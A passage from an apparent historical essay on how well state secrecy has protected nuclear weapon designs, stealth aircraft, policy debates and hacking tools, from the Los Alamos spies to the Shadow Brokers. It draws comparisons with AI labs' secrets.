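American counterintelligence caught some of Soviet intelligence's sources. In early 1943 agents discovered that communists employed at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information through the party to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could into jobs where it could watch them. By April 1944 a Soviet agent in Chicago, a trained engineer, had obtained considerable technical information from employees of Compton's laboratory. The Army had already posted one of these employees to northern Canada when security officers found highly classified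 material in his luggage.

The most important spies were at Los Alamos, and they weren't discovered until after the war. Compartmentation was looser there because Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves that technical progress required scientists to talk across specialities. A well-placed physicist could therefore learn a great deal about the whole weapon just by doing the job.

| Spy | Position | What the Soviet Union received |
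|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos | The design of the plutonium bomb, data on separating uranium by electromagnetism |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos who volunteered to spy at 19 | A second account of the plutonium bomb, methods of purifying plutonium and separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | A sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism |
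| Russell McNutt | Engineer working for a contractor | Plant designs for Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Data on a Canadian reactor, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |

The spies supplied about 10,000 pages, by the count of the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, even though Ridenour had considered the length of technical reports a natural protection. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies. Compartmentation limits what an average employee can give away, but Fuchs was a theoretical physicist who worked close to the centre of the design. David Lilienthal, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission when the British arrested Fuchs, reacted in words quoted by Shapin, "This man was not on the edge of things, he was in the middle."

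### Why the implosion design mattered

A fission bomb has to bring together a critical mass, which is enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb did this by firing one piece of uranium-235 down a gun barrel into another. That method doesn't work with plutonium, which would start reacting and blow itself apart before the pieces had fully met. The Nagasaki bomb instead had a plutonium core surrounded by explosives that squeezed it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the core's density cuts the amount needed to a quarter.

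The Soviet Union needed implosion because of its uranium supply. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's high-quality ore. The Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, but extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Control of the ore might have held the Soviets back longer if they had not had the plans for a plutonium bomb.

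Fuchs and Hall had each volunteered to spy, Fuchs in England and Hall in New York, and each passed on the implosion design. Hall's version was valuable even where it repeated what Fuchs had sent. A single set of plans might have been FBI disinformation or contained an honest mistake, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed. Two people who weren't working together were unlikely to supply the same false detail. The Nagasaki bomb had also shown that the Americans had a working plutonium weapon. Stalin decided to copy the American route as closely as possible because he thought it would be the fastest and most reliable.

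### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the best estimates suggest that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. They had good engineers and strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and their scientists had made much progress in working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction before Germany invaded in 1941. By that estimate, the spies saved the Soviets two or three years. Holloway thinks the spies would have had a bigger effect if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to their reports during the war.

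Michael Gordin is more sceptical in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). Soviet scientists could not just trust what the spies sent, so they checked, rechecked and adapted it. Gordin considers it an open question whether this took less time than working without the material, but he accepts that the material removed a lot of uncertainty.

Holloway is probably closer to the truth, although "1951 or 1952" is a judgement rather than a calculation. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and a team with a working design doesn't have to spend months on alternatives that fail. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history, also credits Fuchs with speeding up the Soviet programme, but doesn't estimate by how much. Gordin's point about uncertainty is important even if he is wrong about time. The spies made a long delay much less likely. Without them, the Soviets might have been lucky and finished in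 1950, but they might also have taken a wrong turn and finished years later.

Even two years could have made a difference. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, and Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev think this was partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. On Holloway's dates, without spies the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb when the Korean War began that June. But the communist victory in China in 1949 had also improved North Korea's prospects, so Stalin might have agreed anyway.

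### The Smyth Report

The Soviets got some of their information from an official American publication as well as from spies. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Wellerstein knows of no other case in which a government released a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. Truman personally approved the release, and the British agreed only under pressure. The Smyth Report, as it became known, sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946.

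Supporters of Smyth's book wanted it published for different reasons. Bush and the chemist James Conant, who had proposed it, thought that citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves feared that, without a clear rule, the half a million people who had worked on the bomb would give away its secrets bit by bit. They could now discuss anything in the book, but they risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went further. According to the Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials expected that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret.

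Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman wrote the first declassification rules for the bomb when they decided what was safe to release. They allowed facts that were already known or fairly obvious, or that had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". They kept the basic nuclear physics but removed implosion completely, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, got two paragraphs. Groves asked for more people's names to be included, because he worried that scientists who felt denied credit would reveal secrets to claim it. This worked better for physicists than for chemists and metallurgists, who sent Smyth angry letters for years.

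Critics thought the Smyth Report gave away far too much. Groves protected technical details, but thought newspapers would soon piece together the general outline whatever he did. His critics thought the outline would help another country most, because it could save that country from spending years on methods that didn't work. The Americans had spent enormous sums exploring several ways of making bomb material, and readers of the report could see which had succeeded.

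Wellerstein emphasises that Smyth's book reveals little about how to make a bomb, despite appearances. Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong" in the conditions of the late 1940s. The Soviets quickly translated the book and used it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they were drafting into their project. Stolen documents were less suitable as a textbook because showing them to thousands of people might have exposed the spies. The book circulated so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn got hold of a copy for two nights in a Soviet prison camp. In *The Gulag Archipelago* he describes lecturing on it from memory to the other prisoners in a Moscow cell.

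The damage also depends on what would have happened without the book. Groves was probably right that much of the outline would have come out within months, although scattered newspaper articles would have been harder to learn from. Neither he nor his critics knew that Fuchs and Hall had already given the Soviets the implosion design, which he had kept out of the book.

The first edition, of which the Army printed about 1,000 copies, did include one detail that Groves considered a borderline secret. Some products of fission interfere with the chain reaction in a reactor, an effect called poisoning, and Smyth wrote that this had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. The sentence is missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September, evidently because someone had second thoughts. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition,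 but their version includes the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that the translators had compared the editions closely and that the secret was "most certainly" compromised.

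## Which weapons designs stayed secret after 1945?

After 1945, secrecy kept weapons designs from the public more effectively than from foreign states. Soviet physicists found the principle of the hydrogen bomb within three years of the Americans, apparently without stealing it, but an American magazine didn't publish it until 28 years after the American discovery. Pakistan obtained European centrifuge designs and China obtained data on a modern American warhead, but both still had to turn the information into working machines. The clearest success of secrecy was the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the US Air Force flew for seven years before admitting that it existed.

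### The hydrogen bomb

When President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, nobody had a design that worked. The bomb would get much of its power from fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy, and an atomic bomb would provide the heat to start it. The physicist Edward Teller favoured a scheme in which the atomic bomb would ignite part of a mass of fusion fuel and the reaction would spread through the rest. The scheme required a lot of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, and didn't seem to work.

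Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach at Los Alamos in early 1951. Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel, and Teller proposed doing this with the bomb's radiation instead of its blast. A heavy case around both parts reflects the radiation onto the capsule, compressing it to many times its original density. The first test, in November 1952, released the energy of more than ten million tons of TNT, but the device weighed about 80 tons and was not usable as a weapon. Teller and Ulam's report of 9 March 1951 is still officially secret. Ford (2015) notes in *Building the H Bomb* that the public version is mostly blank, although most of the report's contents are well known.

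The Soviet Union took a different route, first testing the Sloika, or "layer cake", in August 1953. In this design, ordinary explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, but ordinary explosives were too weak to compress a much bigger version. In January 1954 the physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Andrei Sakharov wrote a short memo proposing to compress a Sloika with an atomic bomb instead. Their sketch shows the two side by side in a heavy box. In November 1955 the Soviets tested a bomb of this kind, which used radiation for the compression.

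Some Americans found this suspiciously quick. The physicist Hans Bethe had called Teller's discovery a stroke of genius outside the normal development of ideas, and Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* asks how several Russians could have had the same idea at once. The obvious suspect was Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, but his last contact with the American hydrogen bomb work was in 1946. In a secret history written in 1952, Bethe argued that a Soviet programme based on what Fuchs knew "must have led to the same failure" as the early American one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), first printed in 1990, quotes this and asks whether the Soviets had another source.

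Teller disagreed with Bethe, pointing out that Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a design that used a form of radiation compression. Both Teller and Bethe had a stake in whether Fuchs had given away something valuable. If he had, the people who had opposed Teller's project after the war looked responsible for wasting an American lead.

Wellerstein and Geist think the Soviets came up with the two-stage design themselves, and their evidence is fairly good. Soviet files show that Fuchs sent detailed accounts of the American work as of 1946 and that the Soviets spent time on a version of Teller's failed scheme, but the files contain no sign of a later spy. Even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists weren't sure that American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if they had copied one. If a spy had supplied the design, Russia's security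 services would have had a motive to say so, since this would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident. The archives are incomplete, so evidence of a spy could still turn up.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that China also moved quickly, testing its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, after the Soviet Union had stopped helping it. So keeping the principle of the hydrogen bomb secret could delay a country that already had atomic bombs and good physicists by a few years at most.

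### The *Progressive* case

By 1979 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs, but the American government still treated how they worked as one of its most important secrets. That year Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, explained it in an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999), he relied on interviews and unclassified literature, and described the bomb in broad terms with some errors.

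Officials met the magazine's editors on 2 March and later offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, told them he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have reached such a secret so easily. The magazine refused the offer, and the government sued under the "born secret" rule. The judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), records that he issued a restraining order on 9 March. A preliminary injunction followed, and together the orders blocked publication for six months.

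Expert witnesses disagreed about the danger of publication. Bethe supported censorship, and the judge cited his affidavit and his standing as a scientist. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California, became the star witness in favor of publication.

The government's position weakened as people showed how much was already public. *At Last*, a Harvard Crimson editorial from that September, lists public libraries, scientific journals and an encyclopedia among the places where the information could be found. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, wrote a letter containing much of the same information, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it. The government then dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

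Officials suspected that weapons scientists had leaked to Hansen. In *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, one man replied that any mistakes Hansen shared with Morland might have come from the same public sources. Outsiders could not tell rediscovery from a leak. The lawsuit had also produced new secrets. Government lawyers told the court that some of the papers they had filed under seal were more sensitive than the article.

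Suing probably hurt the government more than ignoring Morland would have. Readers of a small magazine might have doubted a freelance journalist's theory of the hydrogen bomb, but an injunction gave them reason to think he was roughly right. Officials also couldn't say publicly which passages were dangerous without confirming them.

The harm the article did is harder to judge. The Secretary of Defense had told the court that it would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs spreading. No country is known to have used the article to build one, and anyone who tried would have needed a working atomic bomb first.

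### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan took gas centrifuge designs from the Netherlands that a journalist could not have worked out in a library. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving a higher proportion of uranium-235, which bombs need, near the middle. The principle is simple and was already public, but it is difficult to make thousands of tubes that spin at enormous speed for years without breaking. That depends on exact dimensions, strong metals and good bearings.

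Urenco, a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up around 1970, had developed such machines to make fuel for power stations. It was a business, but its technology could also make material for bombs, so its partner governments treated the designs as secret. Its ownership was still mixed in 2013, when the British and Dutch governments shared it with two private German utilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

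In May 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the partner's advanced plant at Almelo, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology of his career (2005). When he left for Pakistan in 1975, he had blueprints for centrifuges and their components. EFSAS (2021), a research institute on South Asia, reports that he also had contact details for nearly a hundred companies in related fields.

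The secret therefore lasted about four years after the consortium was founded. A secret Dutch official report of July 1979 concluded that Khan could have copied even the 4-M, then a very advanced model, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on nuclear history. The report did not become public until a radio programme obtained a copy in 2005. Until then, most people had assumed that Khan took only older designs, according to Stop Wapenhandel (2005), a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade.

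Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, said decades later that he had received information that year that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports his account that the CIA preferred to let Khan go and follow him. This is one politician's recollection, but if it is right, intelligence officers gave up a chance to stop the loss in order to learn more about it. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes.

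Urenco's other owners didn't hear about this promptly. In January 1980 a member of the British parliament asked Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain. She replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the importance of Khan's activities, and that she couldn't discuss its findings (Hansard (1980)). When three countries share a secret, a careless subcontractor in any one of them can expose it, and the other two may not find out until much later.

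In 2004 Khan confessed to having sold the technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Parts were still reaching Libya long after 1993. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reported that Libya had ordered components for 10,000 centrifuges based on a second-generation Urenco design, and that these began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

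### The W88 warhead

The W88 is a compact American hydrogen warhead that submarines carry on Trident missiles. In 1995, somebody outside China gave the CIA a Chinese document, marked "Secret" and dated 1988, that contained specific design information about the warhead. If the date is right, China had the information about two years before the missile entered service and seven years before the United States found out.

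The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the visitor, according to *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, which reproduces part of a congressional report. It is unclear why China would reveal its own espionage. *China*, a review for Congress (Kan, 2000), suggests, among other possibilities, that China may have wanted to make the visitor credible as a double agent, make its arsenal look more frightening, or set off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States, or that it may have blundered.

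The Cox report, published in May 1999 by a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. It claimed that the thefts gave China design information "on a par with our own" and let it advance from 1950s technology to modern warheads in a handful of years.

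Two members of the committee thought the Cox report went too far. Norm Dicks called it a "worst case assessment" (quoted in a critique by the Carnegie Endowment, 1999), and John Spratt called its claim of parity "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The report itself acknowledged that it was hard to assess how much the losses had sped up China's work because so much was unknown.

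American intelligence agencies had reached a milder conclusion a month earlier. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), which summarised their findings, confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its programme. The information helped Chinese designers focus on promising approaches and avoid poor ones. But the designers had also learned from conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and their own research, and the agencies could not determine how much each source had contributed. The agencies had not seen China deploy any new weapons as a result, and they did not know whether it had obtained any blueprints.

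Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford University (1999) went further in *The Cox Committee Report*. They pointed out that the public evidence for the theft of the W88 design consisted of a single document from a dubious visitor. They also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could produce a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests. A former lawyer for the Cox committee replied that outsiders couldn't judge its main findings because they rested on classified evidence. That is a reasonable answer to the Stanford group but not to the damage assessment, whose drafters included weapons designers and had access to the classified evidence.

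Investigators never publicly identified the source. The FBI concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling nuclear information but not with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. Kan reports that by then the investigation had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China obtained more secrets about missiles than about warheads.

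Later histories haven't settled how much China gained. Hui Zhang of Harvard University has used new Chinese-language sources to describe how China made its warheads smaller. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, thinks Zhang's book *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* supports the view that China used American information to inform its own designs, not to copy warheads directly. He adds that public information is still not enough to measure the benefit. Hecker has an interest in defending his old laboratory, but the damage assessors said the same. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, disagrees and thinks one recent Chinese warhead is probably a version of the W88, at least in its fusion stage. Similar requirements could also lead two countries to similar designs, as they did with the hydrogen bomb.

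### The F-117

The US Air Force was more successful at keeping an aircraft secret. It decided in late 1978 to build a fighter that radar could hardly detect, and the F-117 first flew in June 1981. A unit was ready to use it in combat by October 1983. The Pentagon did not admit until November 1988 that the aircraft existed, and first showed it to the public in April 1990.

*The Black Jet* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) describes how the Air Force kept the F-117 stealth fighter secret. It based the aircraft at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, and delivered each one at night inside a cargo plane. Pilots trained only at night, often starting an hour after sunset. Every week for eight years, staff left their families near Las Vegas, flew to Tonopah on a chartered airliner and came back four days later. They couldn't tell anyone outside the programme where they had been. By 1990 about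 3,500 people worked at Tonopah.

Even so, it became widely known that the aircraft existed, though its shape stayed secret. Press speculation peaked after one crashed near Bakersfield, California, in July 1986, according to The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk*. The model company Testor sold a kit of the supposed stealth fighter, but the kit had smooth curves, whereas the real F-117 is made of flat panels at odd angles, which scatter radar beams away from their source.

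The aircraft's shape was the part worth hiding, because an engineer could tell from a photograph how the aircraft worked. The Pentagon seems to have understood this, since the picture it released in 1988 was taken from an oblique angle. Five months later, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives* article, the magazine obtained and printed a grainy telephoto image that fully showed the outline and wing sweep.

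It isn't known how much the Soviet Union had learned by then, so the F-117 is only known to have been kept secret from the public. The secret was also partly how to apply a published theory. Lockheed's engineers had drawn on a theory of how edges scatter radio waves, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. Soviet designers could read it too, but they had no F-117 to show them how it could be used.

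To keep the F-117 secret, the Air Force barred pilots from flying it in daylight, which made a pilot's first flight in the single-seat aircraft harder. Pilots became disoriented in two fatal crashes, in 1986 and 1987. The magazine partly blames the cockpit layout, and the rule against daylight flying probably added to the risk. The Air Force also couldn't keep the aircraft secret indefinitely, because it wanted to use the F-117 in training with other units and in war.

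### Noshir Gowadia

Noshir Gowadia was an engineer at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped develop the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber. He then worked on classified projects as a contractor until 1997, when he lost his clearance. Between 2003 and 2005 he traveled to China six times to help design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to detect. China had paid him at least $110,000 by the time of his arrest, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*.

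Gowadia mainly sold his expertise rather than documents. He designed the nozzle for China, helped test it and analysed the results, drawing on similar work he had done before. Some of that experience was nearly 20 years old, but China evidently still thought it was worth paying for. He kept this knowledge after losing his clearance, which had only stopped him from learning new secrets.

Gowadia attracted suspicion by aggressively marketing his services through a consulting firm (Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*). Yet Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, testified that Gowadia had offered his knowledge of stealth to foreign countries for about ten years, starting in 1995 (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Jailed Indian Genius Forgotten in the B-2 Bomber's Success Against Iran*).

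*Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2011) reports that Gowadia's lawyers argued at his trial that he had given China only unclassified information. The defence had some plausibility, since general skill is hard to separate from secrets. But the jury convicted him on 14 counts and acquitted him on three, finding that he had sent China classified material, including a file predicting how visible the missile would be to an American air-to-air missile.

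### Materials and manufacturing as a second barrier

In most of these cases, people who obtained the information still couldn't make the weapon straight away.

| Secret | How long it held | What the recipient still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | Under three years against the Soviet Union, 28 against the public | An atomic bomb, enriched uranium, lithium-6 |
| Urenco's centrifuges | About four years against Pakistan | Special metals, precise parts, a large plant |
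| W88 data | Until 1988 or earlier against China | Nuclear tests, ways to manufacture the parts |
| The F-117's shape | About seven years of flying against the public, unknown against the Soviet Union | Radar-absorbing coatings, practice in building and maintaining them |
| Gowadia's knowledge of stealth | Until 2003 at the latest against China | A missile to fit the nozzle to, and a factory |

Jay Davis, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argued in 1999 that even with blueprints of the W88, China would need years of experiments and engineering, and would have to learn how to make both the parts and the tools that make them. *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 1999) notes that critics dismissed this as a whitewash of lax security. Davis had a political reason to play down the loss, but he was probably right about the engineering. The damage assessors thought China was still trying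 to obtain manufacturing and production methods, which it wouldn't have needed if the design information had been enough.

The F-117 shows how much of such skill comes from practice. Its radar-absorbing coating covered every access panel, so mechanics had to remove it and put it back whenever they worked inside. One crew chief said they "learned as we went along". Between late 1983 and 1990, mechanics cut maintenance hours per flight hour by 69 per cent. A spy with a perfect set of drawings would still have had to learn most of this through practice.

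This barrier is weaker when the recipient already has weapons experience and industry. China had been building warheads for decades and ran a series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996, so it could use even partial information. Libya had designs and had ordered a huge number of parts, but it had little industry of its own, and it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant.

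Khan bought the parts and materials that Pakistan couldn't make. His list of suppliers may have been as valuable as his blueprints, because a country that knows which company sells the right steel doesn't have to learn to produce it. Governments can restrict such sales, but they have to know which parts matter and persuade other countries to restrict them too. Buying parts still took time. Pakistan had probably been able to build a bomb for about a decade before it first tested one in 1998.

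A better idea can also reduce the amount of material a weapon needs. The Soviet two-stage bomb of 1955 used about a quarter of the nuclear explosive material that a rival Sloika design needed, and it could be made far more powerful. Whoever obtained the principle of the hydrogen bomb therefore also learned how to get more from a limited supply of uranium.

A country that has lost its secrets can also fall back on Ridenour's "security by achievement". In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the experts who reviewed the damage assessment wrote that other countries had been getting classified American information for decades, but that American research had generally protected the United States by staying ahead of anyone using that information. They worried that research cuts had since shrunk that lead, making each new loss more serious.

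## How well has classification protected policy debates and digital files?

The American government has repeatedly failed to keep classified policy debates and digital files secret, mostly because people with permission to see them leaked or took them. A spy who gets the drawings of a warhead still needs a factory to build it, but a reporter can print an official's account of a secret argument the same day, and a stolen hacking tool works as soon as someone has copied it. Of all state secrets, these most resemble what AI labs have lost to the press and what they fear losing to thieves.

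### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a history of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. The study, later known as the Pentagon Papers, ran to about 7,000 pages, and officials marked it Top Secret. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it, had access to a copy at RAND, which decades later drew up security levels for AI labs. He began photocopying it in October 1969, and the New York Times printed the first instalment in June 1971.

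The government won a court order that stopped the newspaper from publishing for two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled against the government. *The Leaky Leviathan*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2013), treats Justice Potter Stewart's opinion as effectively controlling the outcome. Under Stewart's test, the government had to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A ban on publishing AI research would have to pass the same test. *Outlawing Leaks*, a later essay, describes the result as a balance in which officials could try to keep secrets from getting out but could not stop a newspaper from printing those it had obtained.

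The government didn't manage to punish this leak either. It charged Ellsberg under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 after learning that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

The Pentagon Papers embarrassed several administrations, but they were a history and contained little about current operations. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. One reason may be that Ellsberg, who leaked them, kept four volumes on diplomacy from the newspaper because he thought revealing them would do significant harm. The National Archives didn't release the complete study until 2011.

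### The Iran assessment

In June 2025 a much shorter secret reached the press in a day. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on Sunday 22 June. President Trump announced that they had "completely and fully obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. On Monday the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, issued a classified early assessment that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months. CNN reported the assessment on Tuesday, according to *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025).

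Many people could have leaked the assessment. CNN's story relied on seven people briefed on it, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *US Attack Likely Set Iran Nuke Program Back Mere Months*. Military officials had also given an early version to selected senators, according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). As in the OpenAI board crisis, the secret could be told in one sentence, and some of those who knew it may have wanted to correct the official account.

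Iran probably learned little from the leak about its own nuclear sites, which it could inspect itself. It could learn how much the Americans knew, for example that they believed some of its enriched uranium had left the sites before the strikes. But outside experts already suspected the uranium had been moved. Price and colleagues report that commercial satellites had photographed trucks and bulldozers at Fordo, the most deeply buried site, three days before the attack.

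The leak did more damage to the president's claim. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called the leak treasonous. That Thursday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by telling the public about more intelligence, citing CIA, Israeli and international reports as proof that the strikes had set Iran back by years, according to Just Security.

On 27 June the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Intelligence Committee asked the Justice Department and the FBI to investigate the leak. Crawford and Himes (2025) wrote that they knew of no evidence about who was responsible, and promised to review their own committee's controls. In August Hegseth fired Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) mentions the leak, but the agency's conclusion may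 have annoyed the president as much as its publication did.

### Why officials tolerate leaks

People who leak classified information can be imprisoned under American law, but leaks have been common and the government has seldom prosecuted anyone for them. In 2013 Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media since Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, eight of them under Barack Obama. A Senate committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first six months of 1986 alone. In a survey from the same decade, 42 per cent of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak something to the press, though the question didn't specify classified material. Even among the leaks that officials had reported or documented, fewer than 0.3 per cent led to an indictment.

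The government hardly used the powers it had against leakers. Pozen therefore thinks the usual explanation for why so few are prosecuted, that they are hard to catch and that a trial might reveal further secrets, is only part of the answer. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, which investigated about one in seven. The department's own rules made it hard for prosecutors to demand journalists' records, and Pozen found no evidence that any president or attorney general had considered loosening them. Agencies also rarely imposed administrative penalties, which require no trial. In 2000 Bill Clinton vetoed a CIA-backed bill that would have made it a crime to deliberately disclose any classified information.

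Pozen's own explanation is that leaks are useful to the people in charge. The White House often "plants" classified information by having someone give it to a reporter anonymously. In his example, unnamed officials told reporters that Yemen's government had consented to the CIA's drone strikes there. Pozen assumes the president had approved these leaks. They suggested to Americans that the strikes were lawful, and because nobody had officially confirmed the consent, Yemen's leaders could avoid discussing it at home.

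A planted leak works only if readers can't be sure it was planted. If the government prosecuted every unauthorised leak, people would realise that any leak it left alone had come from the White House. Presidents therefore put up with some leaks they dislike to disguise the ones they want. Many disclosures also fall between leaks and plants, because a senior official has some authority to talk to the press but no clear permission to reveal a particular fact. Pozen calls these "pleaks" and thinks they are more common than pure leaks or pure plants.

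He also found that officials who talk to reporters observe unwritten limits. They consider it disgraceful to name an undercover agent, and most would not reveal intelligence methods or operational details. These norms give some protection to secrets that could get people killed, but almost none to policy arguments, which officials consider fair to share with the press.

In *Creaky Leviathan*, the political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) doubts that presidents choose to tolerate seriously damaging leaks. He points out that experienced observers can often recognise a plant by asking who benefits from it, so letting other leaks go unpunished doesn't disguise it very well. He thinks the government is weaker than Pozen supposes. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would turn to publishers abroad. News organisations and civil liberties groups also resist almost every attempt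 at enforcement, and elected leaders give way to them. And if a president has the right to disclose secrets, plants break no law, so Pozen has less unpunished crime to explain.

Pozen's account seems more accurate for senior officials who have dealt with the same reporters for years, while Sagar's seems more accurate for junior employees who hand over thousands of documents. Pozen accepts that the government treats such employees differently, and says he knows of no senior policymaker who has been accused of leaking thousands of pages.

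The government has since become much less tolerant of leaks. The American Constitution Society (2017) was already worried about the rise in prosecutions under Obama and Trump. In January 2026 the FBI searched a Washington Post journalist's home and seized her devices. Prosecutors later ordered reporters at the Post and the Wall Street Journal to testify before a grand jury, then withdrew the orders (Durkin Richer and Tucker, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, 2026). In July the Justice Department dropped its demand for New York Times reporters' call and text records, and a judge told it to produce internal communications (Deese, *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications*, 2026). The FBI has even investigated Joe Kent, a former head of the National Counterterrorism Center (Bloomberg, *FBI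 Probes Former Counterterror Chief Joe Kent in Leak Inquiry*, 2026).

The crackdown supports Pozen's claim that earlier governments could have done more and chose not to. The withdrawals seem to better fit Sagar's view that governments meet resistance when they try, although the department's reasons for the June withdrawal weren't clear.

### The Shadow Brokers

Hacking tools are the closest counterpart to model weights among the files that governments keep secret. A hacking tool is a program that exploits a flaw in other software. A thief can use a stolen copy of either without knowing how to build one. The big difference is that a hacking tool loses much of its power once the maker of the flawed software repairs the flaw.

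In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the United States. *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier 2017) dates the tools to autumn 2013, so somebody may have had them for almost three years before the public knew.

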